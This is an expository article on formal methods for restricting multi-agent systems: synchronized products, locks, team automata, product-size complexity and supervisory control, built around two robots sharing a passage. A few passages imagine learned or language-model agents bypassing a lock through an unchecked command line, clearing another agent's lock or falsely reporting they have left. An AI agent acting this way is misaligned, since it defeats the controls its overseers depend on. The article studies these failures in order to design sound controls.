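# Restricting the joint behaviour of multi-agent AI systems through synchronization and composition rules

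## Components, joint behaviour and what it means to restrict it

A multi-agent AI system consists of several components that act in a shared environment, such as robots in one warehouse, trading programs on one market, or language-model agents working on the same files. Designers usually limit each component separately by listing what it may do, but these limits can still allow harmful combinations of actions. Suppose two purchasing agents may each spend up to the balance of a shared account. If both read a balance of 100 before either pays, and each then pays 80, the account ends up overdrawn by 60 even though each agent followed its own rule.

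Several branches of computer science have formal methods for ruling out such combinations. What the designer has to write down varies a good deal between methods, but all of them need a way to describe what one component can do, what the components can do together, and which joint outcomes are unacceptable.

### Transition systems and the shared passage

The standard description of a component is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a start state, and labelled steps from one state to another. A transition system with finitely many states is an automaton. For example, a simple traffic light has two states, red and green, and a step in each direction. The label on a step names an event, here the switch to green or to red. An action is an event that a component performs, and the two words are mostly interchangeable. A run is a sequence of steps from the start state, such as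 from red to green and back to red.

When several steps are possible from the same state, the model doesn't specify which one is taken or how likely each is. Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) gives the example of a drinks machine that can dispense either soda or beer after a coin is inserted. A human user might make the choice, or it might depend on a part of the machine that the designer has not yet worked out. A guarantee proved for such a model holds for every possible sequence of choices, including unlikely ones.

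Two robots share a passage with room for one. Robot i has the states Out, Waiting and In. The event ask_i takes it from Out to Waiting, enter_i from Waiting to In, and leave_i from In back to Out. A joint state consists of one state for each robot, so without any rule there are 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The table lists the events possible in each joint state.

| | Robot 2 Out | Robot 2 Waiting | Robot 2 In |
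|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 Out | ask_1, ask_2 | ask_1, enter_2 | ask_1, leave_2 |
| Robot 1 Waiting | enter_1, ask_2 | enter_1, enter_2 | enter_1, leave_2 |
| Robot 1 In | leave_1, ask_2 | leave_1, enter_2 | must never occur |

The joint state (In, In) means a collision, and the robots can reach it in four steps, such as ask_1, ask_2, enter_1, enter_2. All six orders in which each robot asks before it enters lead to this state. When the robots move one at a time, the last step is always enter_1 from (Waiting, In) or enter_2 from (In, Waiting).

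Neither robot's automaton contains the fault on its own. Robot 1 cycles through ask, enter and leave, and In is a valid state because entering the passage is the purpose of asking. A designer who edits each automaton without reference to the other can prevent the collision only by keeping one robot out of the passage for good. If both edited automata still have a run that reaches In, robot 1 can complete its run and stay inside while robot 2 completes its own, because the robots move independently. The system is then in (In, In). The requirement that the robots never occupy the passage together is therefore a coupling constraint, a condition on a joint state or joint action that nobody can check by looking at one component.

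### One step at a time, or several at once

The table assumes interleaving, the convention that one component moves per step, in any order. This loses nothing when the actions are independent. In an example from *Principles of Model Checking*, one program adds 1 to x and another subtracts 2 from y. Starting from x = 0 and y = 7, the result is x = 1 and y = 5 whether the programs act in either order or at the same instant. Order can matter when two actions involve the same variable. If one program doubles x and the other adds 1 to it, then starting from x = 3 the result is 7 or 8, depending on which goes first.

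Some systems move several components in the same step. A joint action consists of one action per component, though a component may also stay idle. *Overview and Roadmap of Team Automata* (ter Beek, Hennicker and Proença, 2025) gives the example of a controller that starts two runners with a single signal, after which each runner reports its finish separately. The paper's notation labels every step with the names of the components that take part, and the others keep their states.

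If the robots can move simultaneously, they can also collide in the passage through a single joint action, in which both enter from (Waiting, Waiting) and go straight to (In, In). Under interleaving, the rule "do not enter while the other robot is In" blocks both of the steps that end in a collision. The rule is too weak for simultaneous moves because neither robot is In when they decide to enter.

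A similar gap opens under interleaving when looking and entering are separate steps. Both robots can look, find the passage empty, and go in, much as the two purchasing agents read the balance before either paid. So a designer has to decide what counts as one indivisible step, and a guarantee can depend on that decision. *Principles of Model Checking* shows this with Peterson's algorithm, which lets two programs take turns using a resource. Each program first raises a flag and then gives priority to the other. If these two steps are reversed, both programs can use the resource at the same time.

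The joint behaviour of a system is the set of all sequences of steps that its components can produce together. Restricting it means removing some of those sequences. A restriction that removes few sequences is permissive, and the most permissive one removes only those it must.

### Bad prefixes, progress and deadlock

Requirements on joint behaviour come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows in a finite run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this by modelling an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For the requirement that the robots are never both In, the run ask_1, ask_2, enter_1, enter_2 is a bad prefix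 because it ends with both robots In, and nothing they do afterwards can undo the violation.

This requirement is also an invariant, a condition that every joint state must meet. A program can check an invariant on a finite model by testing the condition in every joint state that a run can reach. Other safety properties also depend on the path. Suppose the robots must enter in the order they asked. Only robot 1 may enter after ask_1, ask_2, and only robot 2 may enter after ask_2, ask_1, but both runs end in the same joint state, (Waiting, Waiting). A rule therefore needs some memory of the history to enforce this order, because the current joint state does not show which robot asked first.

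A robot that never moves violates no safety property of the passage, so designers also want liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. For example, every waiting robot must eventually enter. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite run can be extended to satisfy. Even if robot 2 has waited for a million steps, it may still enter later. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) uses a lift to illustrate both kinds of property. A call must precede every arrival at a floor (safety), and an arrival must eventually follow every call (liveness).

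The difference between safety and liveness matters when enforcing a requirement from outside. A device that watches the robots and can block their steps can prevent the collision by blocking the step that would complete the bad prefix. A liveness requirement has no such last moment to intervene, and blocking steps does not by itself make anything happen.

Liveness also tends to rest on an assumption about timing. Interleaving allows a run in which robot 2 asks once to enter the passage and then only robot 1 ever moves, repeating its loop. Most people would call that run unrealistic, and fairness assumptions exist to exclude it. *Principles of Model Checking* distinguishes weak fairness, which guarantees turns to a component that is continuously able to act from some point on, from strong fairness, which guarantees them even if the component is only able to act again and again, with interruptions.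 Guaranteeing that robot 2 eventually enters requires strong fairness once a rule keeps it out while robot 1 is inside, because robot 2 then loses and regains its chance to enter each time robot 1 goes round its loop.

Deadlock is a joint state from which no step is possible. An overcautious rule can produce one. For example, a rule that lets a robot enter only while the other is Out prevents the collision, but in (Waiting, Waiting) neither robot may enter and neither has any other step. Each robot's own automaton has a next step in every state, so the deadlock, like the collision, exists only in the combination. The more permissive rule blocks only enter_1 in (Waiting, In) and enter_2 in (In, Waiting). If the robots move one at a time, this rule leaves eight joint states, each with a possible next step.

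### Where a restriction can act

A designer who has settled on the rule must still decide what to attach it to. There are five main places:

- The combinations of actions that may occur in one step. A synchronization constraint lists them. It can leave out every joint action in which both robots enter, or it can tie each entry to the taking of a lock, which is then a third automaton beside the robots.
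- The events that a supervisor disables. A supervisor is an added component that observes events; after enter_1 it would disable enter_2 until leave_1 occurs. It can do so only for events within its reach, and a robot that skids into the passage is beyond it.
- The permissions of each agent. A permission says what an agent may do in which states or after which history, for instance that robot 2 may enter if no older request is pending. Whether robot 2 keeps to its permissions is a separate matter.
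- Each agent's part in a protocol. The designer writes the whole exchange once, say strict turns with robot 1 first, and gives each robot its projection, the share of the exchange that concerns it.
- What each agent may assume of the others. A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee: robot 1 leaves within a minute of entering, provided that robot 2 stays out meanwhile.

The rule need not come from a central authority. *Multiagent Conflict Resolution for a Specification Network of Discrete-Event Coordinating Agents* (Pham and Seow, 2014) studies a small production line in which two producing agents need the same two pieces of equipment and a third agent delivers the finished workpieces. The constraints, such as exclusive use of each piece of equipment, are themselves automata over the events of several agents. Each agent holds back only its own events, and to do this correctly it may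 need the other agents to tell it what they have done.

### Components whose behaviour nobody wrote down

Like the classical theory in general, Pham and Seow start from a given automaton for each agent and compute the restriction from these automata and the constraints. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training, has no such automaton to start from. It may be a reinforcement-learning policy, shaped by trial and reward, or a language-model agent, whose text output a program turns into actions. In both cases, the component's policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, is stored in a large set of trained numbers that nobody can read off as a short list of states and steps.

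If engineers programmed robot 1, they can point to the line of code that makes leave_1 follow enter_1. If they trained it, they know that it left the passage in the tests they ran. It may still stop halfway, or enter without asking, in a situation they did not test.

People who verify such systems treat learned components as substantially different from ordinary programs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates techniques for neural networks and other learned systems from general ones. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, notes that black-box components are difficult to reason about and that training or fine-tuning can invalidate all previous analysis. Ordinary programs change too, but engineers can usually see which lines are different.

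The classical theory is still useful. Its results are about a model, as *Principles of Model Checking* warns, but the same book gives a condition under which they carry over to the real system. If the model can do everything the real system can do in finitely many steps, then every safety property of the model also holds for the real system. We need to compare the two only on the facts that the requirements mention, such as which robot is In.

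This suggests modelling a trained robot very loosely, as an automaton that may attempt any of its events in any state. Almost any policy fits that model, so a safety guarantee derived from it would still hold after retraining. However, a loose model supports fewer guarantees. It allows the robot to stay in the passage forever, in which case no rule that only blocks steps can guarantee the other robot a turn. A tighter model, in which leave_1 always follows enter_1, does support that guarantee, as long as the trained robot actually leaves. Even the loose model covers only the events listed in it. If a purchasing agent finds a way into the account that is not among its modelled actions, a guarantee about the modelled actions does not cover it.

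Each way of restricting joint behaviour gives a guarantee that holds either for every behaviour of the component or only for the behaviour someone assumed. A barrier that stays down while robot 1 is inside keeps robot 2 out whatever robot 2's policy is, provided the barrier works. A guarantee that robot 2 will wait at an open passage depends on its policy, so someone has to establish it again each time the policy changes.

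## Synchronized products and which actions may happen together

After adding a lock to the two robots as a third automaton, a designer can find out what the robots can still do by computing the synchronized product. This is the transition system of the whole, in which components step together on the events they share. Computing it is mechanical, and most of the design work is deciding which events to share.

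### Building the product

Each component i has an alphabet Σ_i, the set of events in which it takes part. An event is private if it appears in only one alphabet and shared if it appears in several. A state of the product is a joint state (q_1, …, q_n), and the product starts with every component in its start state. When a private event occurs, only the component that has it in its alphabet moves. A shared event can occur only when every component that has it in its alphabet is in a state with a step for it, and then all of these components move at once.

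Adobbati and Mikulski (2022), in *Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets*, cover both cases with one rule. For an event a that belongs to at least one alphabet, the product has the step

(q_1, …, q_n) –a→ (q_1′, …, q_n′)

exactly when each component i meets one of these conditions:

- a is in Σ_i, and component i has the step q_i –a→ q_i′;
- a is not in Σ_i, and q_i′ = q_i.

A component can therefore block any event in its alphabet by having no step for it in its current state, but it has no influence on events outside its alphabet. A designer can easily block an event by mistake. If a designer adds leave_1 to a component's alphabet but forgets to give the component a step with this label, robot 1 can never leave the passage.

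A lock has two states, Free and Taken, and its alphabet consists of enter_1, enter_2, leave_1 and leave_2. Either enter event takes it from Free to Taken, and either leave event takes it back. The events ask_1 and ask_2 are private to the robots. The two robots and the lock have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of states, but the product can reach only eight of them from (Out, Out, Free). In four of these, neither robot is In and the lock is Free. In the other four, exactly one robot is In and the lock is Taken.

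After ask_1, ask_2, enter_1, the product is in (In, Waiting, Taken). Robot 2's automaton has an enter_2 step here, but the lock has no enter step in Taken, so the product has none either. After leave_1, the lock is Free and robot 2 can enter. In (Waiting, In, Taken), the lock blocks enter_1 in the same way. It blocks no other steps, so it enforces the permissive rule for the passage, which keeps the robots out of (In, In) without causing a deadlock.

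Martín, Verdejo and Martí-Oliet (2019) build the same arrangement for two trains that share a crossing in *Compositional specification in rewriting logic*. They keep the control in a separate component, so the model of a train only has to describe what a train can do. This separation also helps with proofs. The trains never cross together because each can cross only in step with the control component, which never performs the critical steps for both at once.

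If we take a run of the product and delete every event outside the lock's alphabet, what remains is a run of the lock. Any safety property that the lock satisfies over its own events therefore holds in every product that contains the lock, whatever the other components are. This makes the product useful for systems with learned components, because retraining a robot can't invalidate such a property.

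On its own, the two-state lock guarantees that enter and leave events alternate, but not that the robot that leaves is the one that entered. That second guarantee comes from the robots' automata. Suppose robot 2 is a learned component whose model allows it to attempt any of its events at any time. The product then allows the sequence enter_1, leave_2, enter_2. Robot 2 signals that it has left although it was never inside, which returns the lock to Free and lets robot 2 enter while robot 1 is still in the passage. A language-model agent that clears another agent's lock on a file would cause the same failure.

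A lock with three states (Free, Taken by 1, Taken by 2) removes the problem, because it has no leave_2 transition in the state Taken by 1. The guarantee then covers any policy, as long as each robot can get in only through its enter event and its leave event occurs only when it is out.

### Listing the permitted combinations

Shared-event composition matches events by name. A more general form, due to André Arnold and Maurice Nivat, lets the designer list the permitted combinations of labels directly in a synchronization constraint, usually written C. Wöhrle and Thomas (2007), in *Model Checking Synchronized Products of Infinite Transition Systems*, define C as a set of tuples with one entry per component. Each entry is either a label of that component or ε, meaning the component stays idle. A tuple (c_1, …, c_n) in C gives a step of the product from any state where each component with c_i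 ≠ ε has a step labelled c_i. Those components move together and the rest keep their states.

Shared-event composition is one choice of C. It has one tuple for each event a, with a in the place of every component whose alphabet contains a, and ε everywhere else. For robot 1, robot 2 and the lock, in that order, C has six tuples:

- (ask_1, ε, ε) and (ε, ask_2, ε)
- (enter_1, ε, enter_1) and (ε, enter_2, enter_2)
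- (leave_1, ε, leave_1) and (ε, leave_2, leave_2)

Wöhrle and Thomas leave private events such as ask_1 out of C and let them occur freely, which has the same effect. If C is empty in their version, the components never move together. Complete synchronization is the opposite extreme, where all components take every step together.

C can also combine different labels. The designer adds (ask_1, ask_2, ε) to let both robots ask in the same step, and leaves out every tuple that contains both enter_1 and enter_2. But C restricts only the labels within a single step. Without the lock, leaving out those tuples would not stop robot 2 from entering one step after robot 1. To prevent that, the system needs something, such as the lock, that keeps a record between steps.

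The requirement that at most k of n agents act at once can call for either kind of rule. Suppose the agents call an external service that can handle k calls. If each call takes a single step, a relation on labels is enough:

C = {(c_1, …, c_n) : at least one and at most k of the entries differ from ε}

If ten agents each have one kind of call, a limit of k = 3 simultaneous calls allows 175 of the 1,023 possible combinations. If a call lasts for several steps, from start_i to stop_i, the designer needs a counter automaton with the states 0, 1, …, k. Each start_i raises the count by one and each stop_i lowers it by one. State k has no transition for any start_i, so the next agent has to wait until another one stops. The counter has k + 1 states however many agents there are, and the two-state lock is the case k = 1.

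The counter has the same weakness as the two-state lock, because it records how many agents are active but not which ones. For ten agents and k = 3, an automaton that records the set of active agents needs 176 states instead of four. The restriction is much shorter to write as the counter plus a two-state automaton for each agent i that allows stop_i only after start_i, but the combination still has 176 reachable states.

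### Team automata

A designer can also choose the steps of the product one by one. For each action, *Team automata* (ter Beek, 2003) starts from all the combinations of steps in which at least one component moves, and lets the designer keep any subset. The same components can therefore give many different products, all with the same joint states. One example is an axle with two wheels, each of which can accelerate or brake. If the designer keeps only the steps in which both wheels do the same thing, the axle works. If the designer instead lets only the second wheel accelerate, and lets the wheels brake only when both are moving, the axle is stuck after one acceleration because the first wheel never starts to move.

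With this freedom, the designer can enforce the rule "do not enter while the other robot is In" without a lock, by keeping enter_1 in (Waiting, Out) and (Waiting, Waiting) and dropping it in (Waiting, In). Ter Beek, Carmona and Kleijn, in *Conditions for Compatibility of Components*, call such a product state-sharing, because whether a step may occur can depend on the state of a component that takes no part in it. In a real passage, though, something has to find out where robot 2 is before robot 1 moves, and a lock is one way to do that.

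Choosing individual steps is laborious, so newer versions of team automata have a shorter notation. They divide the actions that components share into outputs, which a component sends, and inputs, which it receives. A system label (out, a, in) names the set of senders, the action and the set of receivers. The designer gives each action a synchronization type, a pair of intervals that limit the number of senders and the number of receivers. The product keeps only the labels that satisfy both limits. For example, ([1,1],[0,*]) allows one sender and any number of receivers, including none, and ([1,k],[0,*]) allows one to k senders with any number of receivers.

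Ter Beek and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the types with a race between two runners. The controller sends start and must receive finish twice before it returns to its start state. Each runner runs between receiving start and sending finish. In shared-event composition, all three components take part in every start and every finish. This works for the start, but after both runners have run, a single joint finish returns them to their start states while the controller still needs a second finish. The runners can do nothing until the next start, which the controller can't send yet, so the system deadlocks.

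Giving start the type ([1,1],[2,2]) and finish the type ([1,1],[1,1]) solves the problem. Without restrictions, each action has seven possible system labels, including a start that no runner receives. The types keep one label for start and two for finish. The runners now report one after the other, in either order, and the second report takes the controller back to its start state. The product reaches nine of the 27 joint states, all of which have a next step.

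Synchronization types specify how many participants an action has, but not which ones. A rule that the first runner must report before the second would therefore need another component or a different notation.

BIP and Reo are two other languages for such rules. In BIP (behaviour, interaction, priority), the designer lists the sets of ports (the points at which components connect) that may act together, and can rank these sets for when several are possible. The race would need three sets: one containing all three start ports, and one for each runner, pairing that runner's finish port with the controller's. This is close to writing out C, and the basic rules do not distinguish senders from receivers. In Reo, the designer builds the rule from connectors, which fix how several ports may interact in one step. One connector would pass the start signal to both runners at once, and another would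 let through one finish at a time. Reo has no direct counterpart to synchronization types, though ter Beek and colleagues note that intermediate ports can express them.

### Events that escape the product and events it removes for good

In a synchronized product, no component can block another's private events. Suppose robot 1 can also skid from Waiting to In, and the lock's alphabet does not contain skid_1. If both robots are waiting and robot 2 enters, a skid by robot 1 still leads to a collision. Adding skid_1 to the lock's alphabet would remove this collision from the model, but the robots in the warehouse could still collide because neither a lock nor a supervisor can prevent a skid.

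It can be hard to identify all of a language-model agent's private events. For example, an agent may have an editing tool that checks a file's lock before writing and a command line that does not. Writing through the command line is then a private event, so the lock does not restrict it.

Synchronization can also remove behaviour the system needs. If the lock shares the enter events but not the leave events, it stays Taken after the first entry and no agent can enter again. Adobbati and Mikulski treat such permanently disabled steps as an unwanted side effect of composition and, where possible, look for them without building the whole product. To check a step, they first compose only the agents that have its event in their alphabets. If the event can't occur there, it can't occur in the whole system, because further agents only add conditions.

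An event that can occur in this smaller product may still be impossible in the full system. In one example, two agents share an event d that they can perform only after an event b. But b also needs a third agent and never occurs in the full system. The algorithm therefore picks a path that leads to the event, adds every agent that shares an event on this path, and checks again. It stops when a path brings in no new agents or when every path has failed. In the worst case, it still builds the whole product.

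Testing for deadlock doesn't find all such faults, since a system is free of deadlock as long as some component can move. Ter Beek and colleagues define two further checks:

- A team is receptive if, whenever components are ready to send an action that needs a receiver, the team can complete the communication.
- A team is responsive if, whenever a component is waiting for inputs that need a sender, the team can supply at least one of them.

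Suppose Alice can send either a or b to Bob, and Bob can only receive a. The team does not deadlock, but it is not receptive because Alice can never send b. If instead Bob waits for b while Carol keeps sending a to Alice, the team still does not deadlock, but it is not responsive because Bob waits forever.

Both checks have a weak version that lets other components take steps first. If the robots send the enter events and the lock receives them, the passage satisfies only weak receptiveness, because in state (In, Waiting, Taken) the lock can't receive enter_2 until robot 1 has left. The weak version requires only that a suitable continuation exists, so guaranteeing that robot 2 gets its turn still requires strong fairness.

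Such checks can also reveal assumptions about the environment. In a variant of the race, an outside signal can set off the second runner before the controller has sent start. Start requires two receivers, but only one is then available, so the race can never begin. Ter Beek and colleagues repair this by deleting the step with the outside signal from the product. The repair is sound only if nobody gives that signal at the wrong moment. A learned runner that sometimes set off on its own would cause the same fault again.

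### How large the product gets

n components with m states each have m^n joint states. For ten robots and a two-state lock at one passage, there are 3^10 × 2 = 118,098 combinations, of which the product reaches 6,144. The lock removes most of the combinations, but the reachable part still more than doubles with every further robot. Adobbati and Mikulski mention a simple voting model with four voters and one person who tries to coerce them, which has almost 300,000 states and 7 million steps.

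A tight constraint can keep the product small. Beldiceanu (2025), in *Generalised Arc Consistency via the Synchronised Product of Finite Automata*, plans the routes of hydrogen containers that circulate between a refill site and several customers. Each container has an automaton for its route, and the constraint C requires all containers to be at different sites at any moment. In one example with four containers, the automata have 7, 29, 13 and 13 states, which makes 34,307 combinations, but the smallest automaton equivalent to the product has only 15 states. In another example the product is empty, which proves that the four routes are incompatible for schedules of any length.

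No known method achieves such savings in general. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether a list of automata has a word in common is PSPACE-complete. A common word is a sequence of events that takes each automaton from its start state to one of its final states. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and it is at least as hard as every other problem that can. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

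Simplifying the automata does not necessarily make the problem easier. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021) proves that the problem stays PSPACE-complete for some very simple classes of automata with only two events. According to *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010), it also stays hard if every state is final in all the automata but one. In that case, the question is whether the product can bring one component into a bad state, which is what a designer wants to know about a safety property.

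A construction in Wehar (2025), *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, helps explain the difficulty. The word is a step-by-step record of a computation on a computer with n cells of memory. For each cell, a small automaton checks that whatever the computer reads from the cell is what it last wrote there. Other small automata check the position in memory and the program's instructions. Each automaton tracks very little, but a record that all of them accept is a correct computation. Many tiny components that have to agree on every event can therefore together encode a very hard problem.

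If the number k of automata is fixed, a search through the product takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with k. Wehar shows that no algorithm can bring the exponent below k if a 1985 conjecture about memory and time is true. He also shows, without any unproved assumption, that the general problem requires at least nearly quadratic time.

Intersecting two automata with n states each is known to require n² states in some cases, but *Intersecting Dense Automata* (Chistikov and Rino, 2026) shows that the number of steps can often be lower than in the standard product. With a fixed set of events, the standard product can have on the order of n⁴ steps, while the paper's construction needs on the order of n³. In this construction, one automaton moves first and the other follows on the same event in a separate step, which avoids pairing every step of one with every matching step of the other.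 This helps when the same event can lead from one state to many others, as it may in a loose model of a learned component.

When a component has infinitely many states, as an agent with unbounded memory does, there may be no algorithm for answering questions about the product. Wöhrle and Thomas study a logic that can express whether one state is reachable from another. If an algorithm can answer every question in this logic for each component, and only finitely many steps of each component are synchronized, then an algorithm can also answer every such question for the product. If even one component synchronizes on infinitely many steps, an algorithm for the product may not exist.

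For learned components, the size of the product depends on how much the designer assumes about them. If a robot may attempt any event at any time, its model needs only one state. Ten such robots and a lock, which is either free or held by one of them, therefore have 11 joint states. This product is enough to show that two robots never hold the lock together. Showing that a robot eventually leaves the passage requires models that assume more about the robots, and these usually have more states.

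## Supervisors that disable events

A designer who adds a lock by hand has to work out the rule and make sure the lock can stop every event in its alphabet. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham started in the early 1980s, provides an algorithm that computes the rule. The designer describes what the system can do, which runs are acceptable and which events can be prevented. The algorithm then finds the most permissive supervisor that keeps the system to acceptable runs, or shows that none exists.

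### Plant, specification and controllability

The plant is the unrestricted system. In the passage example, it is the two robots moving freely through their nine joint states. Let L be the set of all finite runs of the plant, and let K be the specification, the set of runs the designer accepts. The designer also marks the states in which a task counts as complete. For the passage we mark (Out, Out), so a run is complete when both robots are back outside.

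A system is nonblocking if it can reach a marked state from every state it enters, and blocking otherwise. Deadlock in an unmarked state is the simplest kind of blocking. A system is also blocking if its robots can get stuck circling forever through states from which they can't reach a marked one.

Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divide the events into a set Σ_c of controllable events and a set Σ_u of uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. After each run, the supervisor chooses which events to leave enabled, and its choice must always include all of Σ_u. The specification K is controllable if

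K̄Σ_u ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here K̄ contains every run in K and every beginning of such a run, and K̄Σ_u contains each of these followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition therefore requires that no uncontrollable event the plant can perform leads out of K̄. Suppose K contains all passage runs without a collision, and no supervisor can disable enter_2. The run ask_1, ask_2, enter_1 is in K, but enter_2 can follow it and cause a collision, so K is not controllable.

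If K is non-empty and contains all beginnings of its runs, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable. If K is instead a set of completed runs and the result has to be nonblocking, K must also contain every completed run of the plant that lies in K̄, because the supervisor can't make a completed run count as unfinished.

When K is not controllable, the designer has to settle for a controllable part of it. There is always a largest such part, because the union of any number of controllable parts is also controllable. Any prefix of a run in the union is a prefix of a run in one of the parts. An uncontrollable event can't lead out of that part, so it can't lead out of the union either. The largest controllable part is therefore the union of all the controllable parts of K, though it may be empty.

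### Removing states until nothing changes

For finite automata, the largest controllable part can be found by deleting states. If the specification depends on history, such as which robot asked first, the designer first takes the product of the plant with an automaton that records this history. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Remove every state that the specification forbids.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
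3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches a marked state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The repetition is necessary because step 3 can remove a state that an uncontrollable event leads to, so step 2 may then have more states to remove. If the start state remains at the end, the supervisor disables exactly those controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a removed one. If the start state is removed, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

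Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (1987), describe the result as the largest fixed point of an operator Ω, meaning the largest set of runs that Ω leaves unchanged. The computation starts with K_0 = K and repeatedly sets K_{j+1} = Ω(K_j). It must stop because each round deletes at least one state, as *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) notes for its version of the algorithm. With m states in the plant and n in the specification, it takes at most mn rounds. This is fast relative to the number of states, but the plant is itself a product and can have very many states.

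### The passage when some events cannot be stopped

The table gives the result for the two robots under three assumptions about robot 2. Robot 1's events are controllable throughout.

| Events nobody can disable | States removed | States left | What the supervisor disables |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (In, In) | 8 | enter_1 in (Waiting, In); enter_2 in (In, Waiting) |
| enter_2 | (In, In), (In, Waiting) | 7 | enter_1 in (Waiting, Waiting) and (Waiting, In); ask_2 in (In, Out) |
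| enter_2 and ask_2 | every state with robot 1 Waiting or In | 3 | ask_1 in every state |

If every event is controllable, the supervisor enforces the same rule as the lock. If enter_2 is uncontrollable, the supervisor must also prevent the state (In, Waiting), because robot 2 could drive in at any moment. It therefore lets robot 1 enter only while robot 2 is Out, and blocks robot 2 from requesting entry until robot 1 has left.

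If ask_2 is also uncontrollable, (In, Out) must be removed, because the supervisor cannot stop robot 2 from asking and then entering. Robot 1 can then never safely enter. Six states are still safe, but in three of them robot 1 is Waiting with no way back to Out, so step 3 removes them. In the remaining three, robot 2 can enter and leave freely, but robot 1 always stays outside. If ask_1 were also uncontrollable, these states would be removed too, and no safe and nonblocking supervisor would exist.

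Each robot 2 event that the supervisor cannot disable restricts what robot 1 can do. This matters a great deal when robot 2 is a learned component, because the method for computing the supervisor ignores probability. A policy that stops at the entrance 999 times in 1,000 leaves the same three states as one that never stops, and further training doesn't change the result. A barrier that makes enter_2 controllable restores all eight states, even if robot 2 can still request entry at any time.

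The same reasoning applies if robot 1 can skid from Waiting into the passage. The supervisor then keeps robot 2 out whenever robot 1 is Waiting, which leaves seven states.

A supervisor can be much smaller than the plant. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze, a plant with 25 joint states. The animals must never share a room and must always be able to return to their starting rooms, and the supervisor can't close one of the cat's doors. A supervisor with two states is enough. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in.

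Engineers have also applied the theory to larger systems. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) cite a patient support system for a magnetic resonance scanner, with over 6 billion states, and the control of a canal lock in Tilburg. They say there were still few realistic industrial applications, mainly because suitable software was lacking.

### Several supervisors for one system

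A designer with several requirements can compute a supervisor for each and run them side by side, so that an event occurs only if all of them enable it. This usually takes less computation than building a single supervisor for all the requirements. For two specifications with n states each and a plant with m states, Ramadge and Wonham estimate that checking controllability takes on the order of nm steps for each specification separately, compared with n²m for the two combined. If the requirements are all safety properties and the system doesn't have to be able to complete its tasks, the separate supervisors together are exactly as permissive as a single one.

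Combining supervisors is harder when the system must also be nonblocking. In Pham and Seow's production line, the two producing agents may pick up the two shared pieces of equipment in either order. One supervisor can ensure that only one agent at a time holds the first piece, and another can do the same for the second. Each supervisor is nonblocking on its own, but together they allow agent 1 to take the first piece and agent 2 the second, after which each agent waits forever for the other piece. Two sets of completed runs K_1 and K_2 are nonconflicting if every sequence of events that is a prefix of a run in K_1 and of a run in K_2 is also a prefix of a run that belongs to both sets. Two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together exactly when the sets of completed runs they allow are nonconflicting.

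Pham and Seow compute extra modules that resolve such conflicts between two groups of agents at a time, following a plan for which groups to combine first. This avoids building the product of all agents and constraints. But according to Wonham and colleagues, guaranteeing that separate supervisors never block each other can still take exponential effort in general.

So far every supervisor has observed every event. Suppose instead that each robot has its own supervisor, which observes and controls only that robot's events. After ask_1, robot 1's supervisor must either allow or disable enter_1, but it can't tell whether robot 2 is Out, Waiting or In. If it ever allows enter_1 and the other supervisor ever allows enter_2, there is a run in which both robots are In at the same time, so the only safe arrangements keep at least one robot out permanently.

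Decentralized supervision is possible when the specification is controllable and co-observable. Each supervisor decides separately whether to enable the next event, and a fixed method combines their decisions. The specification is co-observable if the combined decision is always right. If one supervisor's decision to disable an event is enough to block it, then whenever an event must be blocked, at least one supervisor able to block it must have observed enough to determine this. The rule for the passage is not co-observable, but it becomes so if each supervisor also observes when the other robot enters and leaves.

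The union of two co-observable specifications need not be co-observable, so co-observability lacks the property that made the single supervisor easy to find. For the two robots at the passage, one solution lets only robot 1 through and another lets only robot 2 through. Neither solution contains the other, and no pair of supervisors limited to their own robot's events can allow both. There is therefore no largest solution to compute, and a designer has to choose one. Even given a co-observable specification, no algorithm can always construct the supervisors in polynomial time unless P = NP.

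The difficulty remains even when the supervisors can send each other messages. According to Wonham and colleagues, Tripakis proved in 2004 that the general problem, with several supervisors, delayed communication and no restrictions on the architecture, is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can determine in every case whether suitable supervisors exist.

Designers can avoid the search by computing one central supervisor and splitting it into a local controller for each agent, a method called supervisor localization. The local controllers provably produce the same joint behaviour as the central supervisor. The computation also identifies which events the agents must report to each other, and the method works only if those reports arrive. It would also fail if a learned agent reported leave_1 before leaving the passage.

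### Disabling one agent's part of a joint action

In the theory above, events occur one at a time. Romanovski and Caines, in *Specification and Supervisory Control for Multi-Agent Product Systems* (2002), extend it to systems in which each step is a joint action by all components. They count a joint action as uncontrollable only if every component's part of it is uncontrollable. A supervisor that can stop enter_1 but not enter_2 can therefore still stop the two from happening together.

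A supervisor often can't forbid a single combination of actions. It can only disable one component's action, which removes every joint action that contains it. Suppose both robots are Waiting and each can either enter or wait. The designer wants to forbid (enter_1, enter_2) and keep the other three combinations. Disabling enter_1 also removes (enter_1, wait_2), and disabling enter_2 also removes (wait_1, enter_2). A synchronization constraint can forbid (enter_1, enter_2) without removing the others.

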